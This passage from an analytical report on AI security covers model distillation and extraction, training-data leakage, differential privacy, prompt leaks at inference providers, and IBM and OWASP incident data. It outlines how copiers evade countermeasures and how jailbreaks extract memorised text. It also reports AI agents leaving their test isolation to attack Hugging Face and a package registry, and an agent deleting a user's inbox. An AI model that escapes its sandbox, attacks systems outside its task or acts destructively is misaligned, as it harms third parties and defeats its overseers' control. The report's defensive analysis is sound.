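Distillation uses the same procedure developers use to fine-tune their own models, so it takes no special skill. It also works with surprisingly few examples. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek took several smaller open models that already had extensive general training and trained them on about 800,000 examples, mostly produced by its own R1 model. They became much better at mathematics and programming. Distillation saves a competitor some of the most expensive work, but it doesn't turn a weak model into an exact copy of a strong one.

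An attacker can sometimes recover some of a model's weights from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reconstructed the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, but the other layers remained secret. The attack relied on a feature that revealed the probabilities of possible next tokens and let users adjust them. OpenAI and Google restricted such features afterwards.

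Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that someone who has extracted a model can also use the copy to recover training data or devise inputs that fool the original. The attacker can test attacks on the copy for as long as necessary without the provider noticing.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

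| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agents that write code and use tools |

The three figures add up to about 16.55 million, which agrees with Anthropic's total. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of it. The total is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek had used to train its smaller models, so it would be ample for distillation if most of the answers were usable.

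The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, or about 22 a day over a month, and plenty of programmers use Claude more than that. A per-account limit strict enough to interfere with the copying would also interfere with ordinary customers. Some accounts may have been much busier than average, however, and therefore conspicuous.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the copiers used commercial proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic blocked an account, another replaced it. Anthropic also said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

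Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies, but it didn't publish enough for outsiders to check, so the details of its account rest mainly on its own word. It also had commercial and political reasons to make the accusation, since it competes with these developers and supports restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Google reported a similar but smaller attempt in the same month, which used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning. Despite the gaps in Anthropic's evidence, there is little doubt that competitors try to copy models this way.

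### Countermeasures against extraction

| Measure | Kind | How a careful copier avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on identity and payment | Conventional | Buys access from a reseller, or uses a stolen key |
| Limits on each account's requests | Conventional | Spreads the questions over thousands of accounts |
| Linking accounts that share an address or payment card | Conventional | Routes requests through proxy services |
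| Classifiers that look for patterns in the questions | Model-level | Varies the wording and mixes in ordinary requests |
| Withholding probabilities and reasoning | Model-level | Trains on final answers, or asks the model to explain its steps |
| Altering answers so that they make poor training data | Model-level | Rewrites or filters the answers before training |

Anthropic said it was using or developing both conventional measures, such as account checks, and classifiers. The conventional measures make each account harder to get, which matters more to someone who needs 24,000 accounts than to someone who needs one. The classifiers are meant to detect patterns across requests that account checks miss. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training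 data. A business that has the model read thousands of similar invoices may send a similar number of requests, so the classifier has to distinguish bulk work from copying by the content of the requests.

Withholding information from every customer avoids that problem, but honest developers lose the information too. A model's written reasoning is particularly valuable to someone copying the model, because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore hide some of it. To let a conversation continue, they may send the reasoning to the customer's application in encrypted form, and the application returns it with the next request. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that researchers could use weaker models to recover the reasoning from the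 encrypted blocks, along with passwords and keys. Public logs contained thousands of such private items. The encryption, a conventional control, failed because a model that could read the protected text could also reveal it.

No measure in the table prevents extraction while keeping the service useful, because a copier can train on the same answers that customers pay for. The realistic aim is to make copying slower and more expensive. This matters a great deal to a developer whose lead over competitors lasts only months, but very little to a company running a model that anyone can download.

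### Recovering training data from a model

A model can also reveal its training data. *Securing AI Systems* distinguishes six ways of learning about that data, of which three matter most here. Writers sometimes call all of them model inversion, but in its narrower sense the term refers only to the second.

**Membership inference** tests whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful in itself, since being in a dataset of patients with one disease reveals a diagnosis. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than similar new text, so a simple attack measures the model's loss, or prediction error, on the record and classifies it as training data if the loss is low. Stronger attacks train other models with and without the record to learn what loss to expect in each case.

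These attacks work less well on large language models than theory might suggest, because each model is trained on an enormous amount of text and often on each document only once. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested the stronger kind on models of up to a billion parameters. The attacks did better than guessing, but in realistic settings the AUROC stayed below 0.7. Such attacks are a greater danger to a small model that a hospital has fine-tuned repeatedly on a few thousand records.

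**Inversion** works backwards from outputs to a likely input. In the classic 2015 demonstration, researchers had only a person's name and access to a face-recognition model. They kept changing an image to make the model more confident that it showed that person, until they had a recognisable face. The result is often a blend of everything the model associates with a name, so it may not match any single record.

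**Verbatim extraction** gets a language model to recite text it has memorised. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually began to produce other text, and for about $200 they collected more than 10,000 passages that matched training data. Developers have since made their models more resistant to such attacks, but the memorised text remains in the weights. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a jailbreak. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 recited most of it without a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. Text from such a famous book appears many times on the web, which makes memorisation much more likely, so these results are weak evidence that an attacker could extract an email that appeared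 only once.

Wang and Luan describe earlier work showing that extraction can be reduced to membership inference. The attacker has the model generate a lot of text, then tests which passages were probably in its training data. Wang and Luan add that poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, so an attacker who can add to the training data may learn more about other people's records.

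Conventional controls are best applied here before training. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets. One credential gave access to a store of personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. Ayrey writes for Truffle Security, which sells software for finding such credentials, but the count includes only credentials that still worked. A model trained on these datasets might memorise some of the credentials, although a thief could also download the datasets and search for them. Cancelling a credential makes it useless to the thief and to anyone who extracts it from a model. Personal data such as a diagnosis can't be cancelled, so the developer has to remove the record or limit what the model can learn from it.

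### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

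If ε is small and δ is close to zero, the two datasets are almost equally likely to produce any given model, so nobody can learn much from the model about whether the record was there. If an attacker starts with even odds that a patient was in the data, their confidence can rise to at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. That is about 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 88% for ε = 2 and over 99.9% for ε = 8. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone provides very little protection, though real attackers may end up much less confident than the limit allows.

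In the usual method, the software works out at each training step how each example would alter the weights, shrinks any change above a set size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. The size limit keeps any one example from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect that remains. This model-level control is unusual because its guarantee holds against any attack on the finished model, including ones nobody has invented yet.

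The noise also hides useful detail. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with a billion parameters and an ε of 2, was then the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google found no detectable memorisation in its tests, but judged the model about as capable as ordinary models from some five years earlier. Private training also takes more computing power, because each step has to process far more examples to average out the noise. These drawbacks are probably too great for a general assistant. They are smaller for a bank that fine-tunes an existing model on customer records, because only the fine-tuning has to be private.

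The guarantee of differential privacy depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in hundreds of sequences has much weaker protection. A bank would want the guarantee to cover everything about one customer. Differential privacy also protects only training data. If an assistant looks up a client's file and puts it in the prompt, noise added during training won't keep the file's contents out of the answer.

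### Secrets planted in prompts

Data in a prompt can leak without the model's involvement. In an experiment from July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. The prompts contained canaries, fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them, such as unique web addresses and keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each canary went to one provider in one request, so any use of it showed which request someone had read. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and privacy settings that providers ignored.

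In the most serious case, intruders stole a couple of hundred keys, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They tried some of the keys within hours. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that they looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense, and added new users to keep their access. Some of the stolen prompts can't have leaked from a model, because the provider had rejected the requests before they reached one. Moore concluded that someone was copying the traffic where it entered the provider's systems.

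Other losses involved no intruder. Many customers reach a model through a marketplace that passes requests to whichever reseller or host offers a good price. Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and found that someone later used the secrets sent by certain routes. The resellers could read and keep prompts with ordinary logging. UA.News reports that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory visited the addresses Moore had planted in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention, a setting meant to prevent storage. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone in China opened one address 24 days after Moore sent it. It also cautions that the study doesn't show that all providers disclose prompts.

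OpenRouter, one of the largest marketplaces, responded within days. Its statement, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), says that it removed three providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). It also says that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter's own systems. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the three providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. OpenRouter's statement links to notices from those companies but doesn't say that they are the ones it removed. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had still not named the three on 1 December.

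The causes these companies gave, as ENTER.CO summarises them, would be familiar to any security team:

- At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a credential for a code repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was processing requests and obtained credentials from it.
- At Novita, a routing mistake sent some requests to the model's developer, MiniMax, from 28 May to 11 November.

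The agent at Together AI made an error, but the prompts were exposed because a leaked credential worked and someone had kept the samples. Better credential management, monitoring and checks on where requests go might have prevented the three losses. Training the hosted models to resist injection or adding differential privacy would not have prevented any of them.

Customers can't install those controls at a provider, but they can reduce what they expose. Moore advises them to run models on their own machines where possible, or otherwise to deal directly with a major provider. A filter like the one Uber uses would remove keys and passwords before a prompt leaves the company. Companies could also plant their own canaries, as OpenRouter now plans to do. But a canary reveals copying only when someone tries to use it. A thief who read a confidential merger plan in a stolen prompt would have no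 fake key to try, so the experiment would not have recorded the theft.

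## What the incident data show

In Moore's experiment, companies lost their customers' prompts through a leaked credential, a compromised server and a routing mistake, and nobody had to attack a model. If most real losses happen in these ways, conventional controls deserve most of the money. Two sources cover enough incidents to test whether they do, though neither was designed to: IBM's annual survey of organisations that have had a data breach, and OWASP's round-ups of AI incidents, published every few months.

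### Who answered IBM's survey

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the survey, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. For the 2026 edition, Ponemon interviewed more than 3,550 security leaders and executives at 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026).

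Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 21% of breaches involved AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier. That is about 126 of 602 organisations, compared with 78 of 600. The survey covered only organisations that had been breached, so the 21% is not the chance that a company will suffer an AI breach in a given year.

This figure is easily confused with two others from the same survey. IBM (2026) reported that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, whether or not the victim had a model. The survey also found that 43% of organisations, up from 20%, had an incident involving shadow AI, or AI tools that employees use without approval. Companies deal with shadow AI mainly by finding out which tools their staff use and controlling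 what staff can send to them.

The rise from 13% to 21% may partly reflect better detection. IBM (2025) reported that another 8% of organisations in the earlier survey did not know whether attackers had compromised their AI. If attackers had compromised the AI at all of these organisations, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%. That is an extreme assumption, and wider use of AI probably explains some of the increase, but the two figures don't show that attacks on AI grew by 60%.

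IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) describes its sampling as unscientific, so readers can't calculate margins of error. It says that Ponemon recruits different organisations each year and that the sample probably leans towards organisations with mature security or privacy programmes. The average company may therefore have weaker conventional controls than the survey suggests.

### The missing access controls

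The most quoted result is that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. On its own, this says little about what access controls prevent, because most organisations in the survey lacked them. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. Combining the two percentages gives a rough comparison:

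| | Organisations | With an AI breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used access controls on AI | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| Did not | 361 | 116 | 32% |

On these figures, an organisation without access controls was about eight times as likely to report an AI breach. This is weaker evidence for the network-centric approach than it appears, because one question asked about "proper" controls and the other about any controls. An executive whose company has just lost data through a chatbot may well decide that its controls weren't proper, even if an identical company without a breach would consider the same controls adequate. Organisations that control access to their AI probably also do other things well, which could explain part of the difference.

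Some of the effect is probably real, however. According to Baker Donelson, only 46% of organisations secure the accounts, keys and other credentials that software uses within AI workflows. Anyone who obtains such a key can use the model or its data without attacking the model. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM's researchers, who attribute incidents to "basic enforcement gaps that don't even require attacker sophistication". But limiting who may use an assistant does not stop a hidden instruction in a supplier's proposal from reaching the model through an employee who is allowed to use it.

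### Entry points around the model

IBM says the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). An API is the interface one program uses to send requests to another, as when an office assistant queries a hosted model. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) concludes that companies mainly face familiar problems with identities, APIs and cloud settings, rather than people jailbreaking their chatbots.

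Each of the two leading causes accounts for about 34 of the 126 affected organisations. Together they cover at most 54%, and less if any organisation named both, so at least 46% named neither.

The 2025 survey results even suggest the opposite. Respondents could give more than one answer. The last column gives IBM's percentages as approximate numbers of organisations.

| Type of AI incident, 2025 | Share of affected organisations | Organisations, out of 78 |
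|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, including applications, APIs and plug-ins | 30% | 23 |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 |
| Model evasion | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 |

Supply-chain compromise was the most common answer in 2025, but inversion, evasion, injection and poisoning together received about 72% of the answers. IBM could have reported that most AI incidents that year involved an attack on the model itself. The model's surroundings looked like the main problem because IBM split those attacks into four categories but grouped APIs, applications and plug-ins into one. Cloud misconfiguration does not appear among the 2025 incident types, so its joint first place in 2026 may be partly due to a change in the list of answers.

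### The averages for inversion and injection

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that inversion and prompt injection were the most expensive kinds of AI incident, averaging $6.07 million and $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. A seller of model-level controls could argue from these figures that attacks on models are rare but unusually damaging.

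IBM's announcements don't give the number of organisations behind either average, but the percentages set some limits. If IBM drew its causes from a single list on which the top answers received 27%, neither inversion nor injection can have affected more than about 34 organisations. If their shares were the same as in 2025, the numbers would be:

0.24 × 126 ≈ 30 organisations for inversion

0.17 × 126 ≈ 21 organisations for injection

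In groups this small, a few companies can change the result. A breach in the United States cost $11.5 million on average, about $6.5 million more than a typical breach worldwide. Replacing one typical company with an American one in a group of 21 would raise the group's average by about $0.31 million, more than the difference between inversion and injection. Three replacements would account for the whole $0.9 million by which injection exceeded the global average. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the figures IBM published don't rule it out.

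The highest averages in a survey also tend to overstate the true costs. When a survey divides 126 organisations among several kinds of incident, some kinds will look expensive by chance, and those make the headlines. Baker Donelson also reports that cloud misconfigurations affecting AI were among the costliest incidents, so the survey doesn't clearly show that manipulating a model costs victims more than an ordinary cloud mistake.

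Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports that incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million on average, against $4.70 million for other incidents. If the first figure covered only the 21% of organisations with a breach of AI models or applications, the average for all breaches would be about $4.83 million. The actual average was $4.99 million, which would require AI incidents to make up around 46% of the total. The $5.33 million figure therefore probably covers a wider group, perhaps including incidents involving shadow AI, so the extra $630,000 should not be treated as the cost of an attack on a model.

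### Whether victims can recognise these attacks

The survey relies on interviewees knowing how their organizations were attacked. Ponemon's interviewees in 2025 included chief executives, heads of operations, finance staff and risk managers as well as security specialists. They can usually say whether an intruder stole customer records. Model inversion is much harder to identify because the attacker only sends the model queries and reads its answers. An investigator would have to find those queries among ordinary traffic and show that the answers revealed training data.

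It would be surprising if 19 organisations in the 2025 sample had done this. Some respondents may have chosen "model inversion" whenever an AI system disclosed confidential information. If an assistant opens the client list and repeats it to the wrong person, the company has a serious breach, but nobody has reconstructed any training data. Differential privacy would protect against inversion but not this leak, so the wrong label could lead a company to buy the wrong control.

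The figure for poisoning is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. About 12 organisations reported it, but nobody appears to have publicly confirmed such an attack on a deployed language model outside research. Some respondents may have meant older kinds of model, such as a spam filter that learns from users' reports. Others may have inferred poisoning from a model's strange behaviour, which can have many causes.

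Most organisations that had an AI model breached were not well equipped to identify the cause. In the 2025 survey, only 23% of them carried out adversarial testing, and only 16% used AI security tools. A company that can't detect prompt injection may blame it for an unexplained leak, or may record a successful injection as misuse of an employee's account, so the incident data could overstate or understate how often injection occurs.

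IBM sells data-security products and services, and its article on the 2026 results ends with links to several of them. Its main conclusion, that many AI breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding environment, suits a company with a broad range of conventional products. But IBM also warns of attacks that change how models "reason and respond", which is a reason to buy model-level protection. Its commercial interest therefore doesn't clearly favour one layer.

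### OWASP's incidents, sorted by control

OWASP's round-ups describe individual cases, so readers can ask what would have prevented each one. OWASP calls the cases "selected" and says its first-quarter report for 2026 is not meant to be exhaustive. The round-ups therefore can't show how common an attack is, only what sort of case the editors found important.

The table covers eleven incidents. Eight are from the first-quarter round-up, as listed by Claw Times (2026), a news site about AI agents. The other three are from the third quarter and are highlighted by SC Media (2026) in a summary produced in partnership with OWASP. The last two columns are this report's own classification.

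| Incident | What happened | Most direct protection | Could a model-level control have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government agencies | Attackers used Claude and other AI tools to prepare intrusions, and exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data | Conventional: the agencies' own defences | Yes, if the AI companies had blocked the requests |
| OpenClaw | A personal AI agent deleted the contents of a user's inbox | System-level: approval before deletion | Yes, a more careful model might have asked first |
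| Meta | An internal agent exposed data after a failure of permissions or configuration | Conventional: access management | Probably not |
| Google's Vertex AI | Default permissions could let an agent reach data and credentials beyond its task | Conventional: fewer permissions | Not much |
| Claude Code | Source code leaked, and a malware campaign used the leak as bait | Conventional: release checks and malware protection | No |
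| Mercor | Compromised versions of the LiteLLM tool led to a breach at this supplier of AI training data | Conventional: control of software updates | No |
| Flowise | Attackers exploited a flaw that let them run code on servers | Conventional: patching | No |
| GrafanaGhost | Hidden instructions opened a route for data to leave through Grafana's AI feature | System-level: limits on where output can go | Yes, resistance to injection |
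| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents under test broke into production systems | Conventional: isolation and protection of credentials | Yes, restraint by the model |
| Software package worms | Self-spreading malware infected hundreds of packages | Conventional: control of software updates | No |
| Public Python registry | A Claude agent under test published a malicious package | Conventional: isolation of the test | Yes, restraint by the model |

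Conventional controls were the most direct protection in nine cases and system-level controls in two. Model-level controls were not the most direct protection in any case, but might have helped in five.

The zero understates what model-level controls could contribute, because it counts only cases where they were the most direct protection, and that is nearly always a fixed rule. A rule that blocks deletion stops every unapproved deletion, whereas training a model to be careful only makes a mistake less likely. The five cases in the last column are a fairer measure, although in two of them a developer was testing its own model, and in the Mexican case the victims had no control over the model.

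Some of the classifications are debatable. Restricting an agent's ability to publish software might count as a system-level control, which would reclassify the last incident and make the tally eight to three. Hindsight also biases the tally toward conventional controls, because investigators can find an overly broad permission after almost any breach. The agencies and companies in the table presumably had some access management and patching already. Their losses show that better controls would have helped, but not that another year of ordinary effort would have produced them.

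Who caused each incident matters more. Criminals or other outside attackers caused five of the eleven: the Mexican breach, the malware campaign around Claude Code, the Mercor breach, the attacks on Flowise and the worms. Conventional controls were the most direct protection in all five. An agent or its configuration caused four others, with no reported attacker. The remaining two, Vertex AI and GrafanaGhost, were weaknesses that someone discovered, with no reported theft. GrafanaGhost is the only clear prompt injection in the table, so none of the five outside attacks depended on one.

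The reports can blur that distinction. Claw Times writes that someone exploited Vertex AI. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, researchers had uncovered a scenario in which an agent could abuse its permissions. A count of exploited systems based on Claw Times would include an attack that SC Media doesn't describe.

OWASP's labels can mislead in a similar way. It lists the Mexican breach under excessive agency, among other headings, even though the intruders' AI tools did what the intruders wanted. Removing every AI agent from the agencies' networks would not have prevented the attack.

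Including the second-quarter round-up would probably make the tally less one-sided. OWASP says its six cases show how AI integrations, coding tools and browser agents turn "ordinary inputs or delegated access" into security exposure. It advises defenders to restrict tools and credentials, record where inputs came from and monitor what agents do. Most of that advice concerns system-level controls.

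### Flaws in the software around the model

AI systems depend on a lot of new software that connects models to tools and data. LiteLLM, for example, lets developers use models from many companies through one interface. It handles the API keys for those services, so an attacker who can alter LiteLLM can steal the keys and has little reason to manipulate a model.

The Mercor breach began with compromised versions of LiteLLM. SC Media reports fears that the breach exposed contractors' information and details of how leading AI companies prepare their training data, and says that Meta paused its work with Mercor. A company can reduce this risk the same way it would for accounting software, by approving each new version of a package before its servers install it and by giving each program only the keys it needs.

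Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, had a more traditional flaw. It let an attacker run code on the server through a setting for connecting tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The flaw's identifier, CVE-2025-59528, dates from 2025, and the attacks appear in a round-up for early 2026, so at least some victims probably had time to install a corrected version. Claw Times lists several other serious flaws that researchers published in the days after the round-up, including one in the MCP feature of a tool for managing web servers that was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Attackers might use these flaws in the future, but their publication is not evidence that anyone has done so.

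The package worms did more damage. They spread through the public packages from which programmers assemble software. According to SC Media, the first wave compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million downloads between them. OpenAI confirmed that the malware had reached two employees' devices and that the attackers had stolen a limited amount of credential material. A second wave put backdoors into 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. (The download figure counts how often people had fetched the packages, and many of those downloads presumably contained no malware.)

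The worms also used the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, as additional ways to run their code. In these attacks, the assistant is another program that starts automatically on a developer's machine. Making its settings read-only and monitoring them for changes would help, and neither measure requires judging what the model reads.

Researchers at Wiz advise organisations to worry about their infrastructure before they worry about prompt injection. Wiz sells cloud security, so the advice favours its own products, but the five attacks by outsiders in the table support it. Like Lai and Spring's argument, the advice is about what to do first, so it is less useful to a company whose conventional controls are already good.

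### Models that reached systems outside their tests

Two of the third-quarter incidents had no human attacker. The more serious was the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environments during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems through exposed credentials and vulnerable applications. SC Media reports that they ran code on 41 production machines and gained access to private repositories and credentials.

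The failure at Anthropic was simpler. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In the case OWASP describes, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public Python package registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The agent used credentials from one of them, a security scanner, to enter a security company's infrastructure. The package could not have reached anyone if the evaluation had not been connected to the real registry.

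| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What failed around the model | Isolation that contained exploitable software | Isolation that somebody had set up wrongly |
| What failed at the victim | Exposed credentials and application flaws | Exposed credentials |
| What the model did | Attacked systems outside its task | Attacked systems outside its task |

The first two rows describe conventional failures, but the third still matters. In another of the year's cases, the isolation also failed, but a newer model limited the harm by stopping when it recognised that it had reached the real internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in OpenAI's evaluation joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the other 500 may have had no opportunity to join, but the split suggests that agents in the same evaluation don't all behave alike.

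A developer can't rely on a model to stop, because the model has to notice that a target is real and then give up a task on which it may be making progress. If it believes it is in a simulation, it lacks that reason to stop. Training a model to stop is still useful because engineers will sometimes misconfigure an environment, and the training adds a layer that fails for different reasons than the environment does. According to SC Media, the round-up similarly found that restrictions written into prompts can't reliably contain agents, and it recommended stronger isolation, narrower credentials, control over publishing, and monitoring.

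These incidents are weak evidence about ordinary deployments because the developers were testing unusually capable models on hacking tasks. An office assistant that summarises proposals has a different goal and usually different tools. The incidents are better evidence about the threat to companies like Hugging Face, which may now have to defend themselves against many agents at once. The usual fixes to credentials and applications protect against those agents as they do against human attackers.

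### Why attacks on models are missing from the record

Some of the prompt injection incidents that seem to be missing from OWASP's data may have gone unrecognized. An intruder who copies a database may leave unfamiliar logins, new files and a burst of outgoing traffic. But if a hidden instruction makes an assistant omit a complaint from a summary, the summary still looks normal. The company may never investigate, and if it does, its logs may not contain the text that the model read.

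IBM's survey also leaves out some cases because it defines a breach as an event that puts confidential records at risk. An applicant who uses hidden text to get an interview doesn't expose any records, nor does a supplier who gets an AI assistant to praise a bad proposal. A fraudulent payment may not count either, even if it costs more than a leak. The 2026 survey covered only breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records, which leaves out the largest ones.

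No reporting duty would reveal these cases. Data breach laws generally cover exposed personal data, and the European duty to report exploited vulnerabilities covers flaws in products. The recruiter whose model followed a hidden instruction has no exposed data to report. The product may have no legal flaw either, since its maker never promised that the model could tell instructions from data. OWASP fills part of the gap by collecting cases from online sources and direct reports, for which it provides a form. But a company that lost money because its assistant followed a stranger's instructions has little reason to report it.

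Research has the opposite effect on the count. OWASP (2025) says its round-up includes both documented exploits and research that uncovers vulnerabilities. The issue for the second quarter of 2025 listed a jailbreak of GPT-4.1 alongside a voice scam aimed at banks. Researchers prefer to study new attacks and have good reason to publish them, so demonstrations probably make up a larger share of known attacks on models than of known attacks on servers. For instance, almost all of the eleven published attacks on agents came from one researcher.

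Incident data also depend on how attackers choose to get in. While stolen keys and unpatched servers are plentiful, a criminal has little reason to spend weeks finding words that will deceive a model. The data therefore reflect companies' current defences, and a company that improves them will face a different mix of attacks. Suppose that 80 of every 100 successful attacks come through ordinary weaknesses and 20 through the model. If better conventional controls stop 90% of the 80, 8 remain, and the model accounts for 20 of the 28 attacks that still succeed, or 71%. That share would be higher if some of the attackers who failed then tried the model.

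An organisation with exposed credentials and slow patching can apply the incident data to itself with little adjustment, because its weaknesses resemble those of the victims. The data are less useful to an organisation with good conventional controls, because most of the incidents involve stolen keys and reveal little about the attacks that could still succeed against it. Such an organisation can collect better evidence from its own near misses. If it records each action that a rule outside the model blocks, along with the text the model had just read, it will find some of the injections that succeeded against the model but caused no loss. Public databases rarely include these cases because there is no damage to report.

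## Estimating what a model-level control adds

An organisation that is considering a model-level control needs to know how much loss it would prevent with the existing controls still running. Safety engineers assess a risk by its likelihood and its severity, as Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. For each path an attacker could take, the two combine like this:

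expected loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt passes every control × loss per success

The total is the sum over all paths. A control's added protection is the total without it minus the total with it. If the control only changes the chance of success on one path, this simplifies to:

added protection = attempts × loss per success × (chance without the control − chance with it)

The number of attempts is the hardest term to estimate. A company can get a rough figure from its own logs and try a range of values around it, but it can't get one from surveys of breached organisations, such as IBM's.

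### A worked example

Suppose a company's office assistant reads suppliers' documents and can open client files. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Path | Attempts per year | Loss per success | Chance, weak conventional controls | Expected loss | Chance, strong conventional controls | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 200 | $200,000 | 5% | $2,000,000 | 0.1% | $40,000 |
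| Prompt injection | 100 | $50,000 | 4% | $200,000 | 2% | $100,000 |
| Tampered model file | 10 | $150,000 | 10% | $150,000 | 1% | $15,000 |
| Total | | | | $2,350,000 | | $155,000 |

To get from weak to strong controls, the company gives staff physical security keys, accepts only safe file formats from developers it knows, and blocks connections to unapproved addresses. Blocking those connections also halves the success rate of prompt injection, because some hijacked sessions can no longer send data out.

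A classifier that stops 80% of the injections that would otherwise succeed would save $160,000 a year, or 7% of the total, if conventional controls are weak. Strengthening those controls would save $2,195,000, nearly 14 times as much. Once the company has strengthened them, the classifier would save $80,000, or 52% of what remains, while a perfect fix for both other paths would save $55,000.

The classifier's share of the total rose from 7% to 52% while its value in dollars fell by half. A vendor who says it halves the remaining risk and a sceptic who says it removes 7% could both be right, depending on the customer each has in mind.

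The number of injection attempts and the other controls in place affect the estimate more than the classifier's exact accuracy does. If attackers who can no longer use stolen passwords triple the number of injection attempts, the classifier saves $240,000. The company could also add a system-level rule that stops the assistant from sending anything out after it has read a stranger's document. If that rule prevents 90% of the injection losses, the original 100 attempts cost $10,000 a year and the classifier saves $8,000. Raising the classifier's rate from 80% to 90% would then save only another $1,000.

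### When one text defeats both layers

The 80% in the example is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifier stops. Vendors more often report the share of all attacks that their product detects. The two figures are equal only if the classifier's failures are independent of the model's.

A buyer also needs independence between two controls to multiply their failure rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this arithmetic and argues that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth". Suppose a model follows 10% of hidden instructions and a classifier misses 10%. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the classifier misses the same instructions that the model follows, 10% get through and the classifier adds nothing.

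Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two failure rates on the same inputs and ρ as the correlation between the failures,

chance that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

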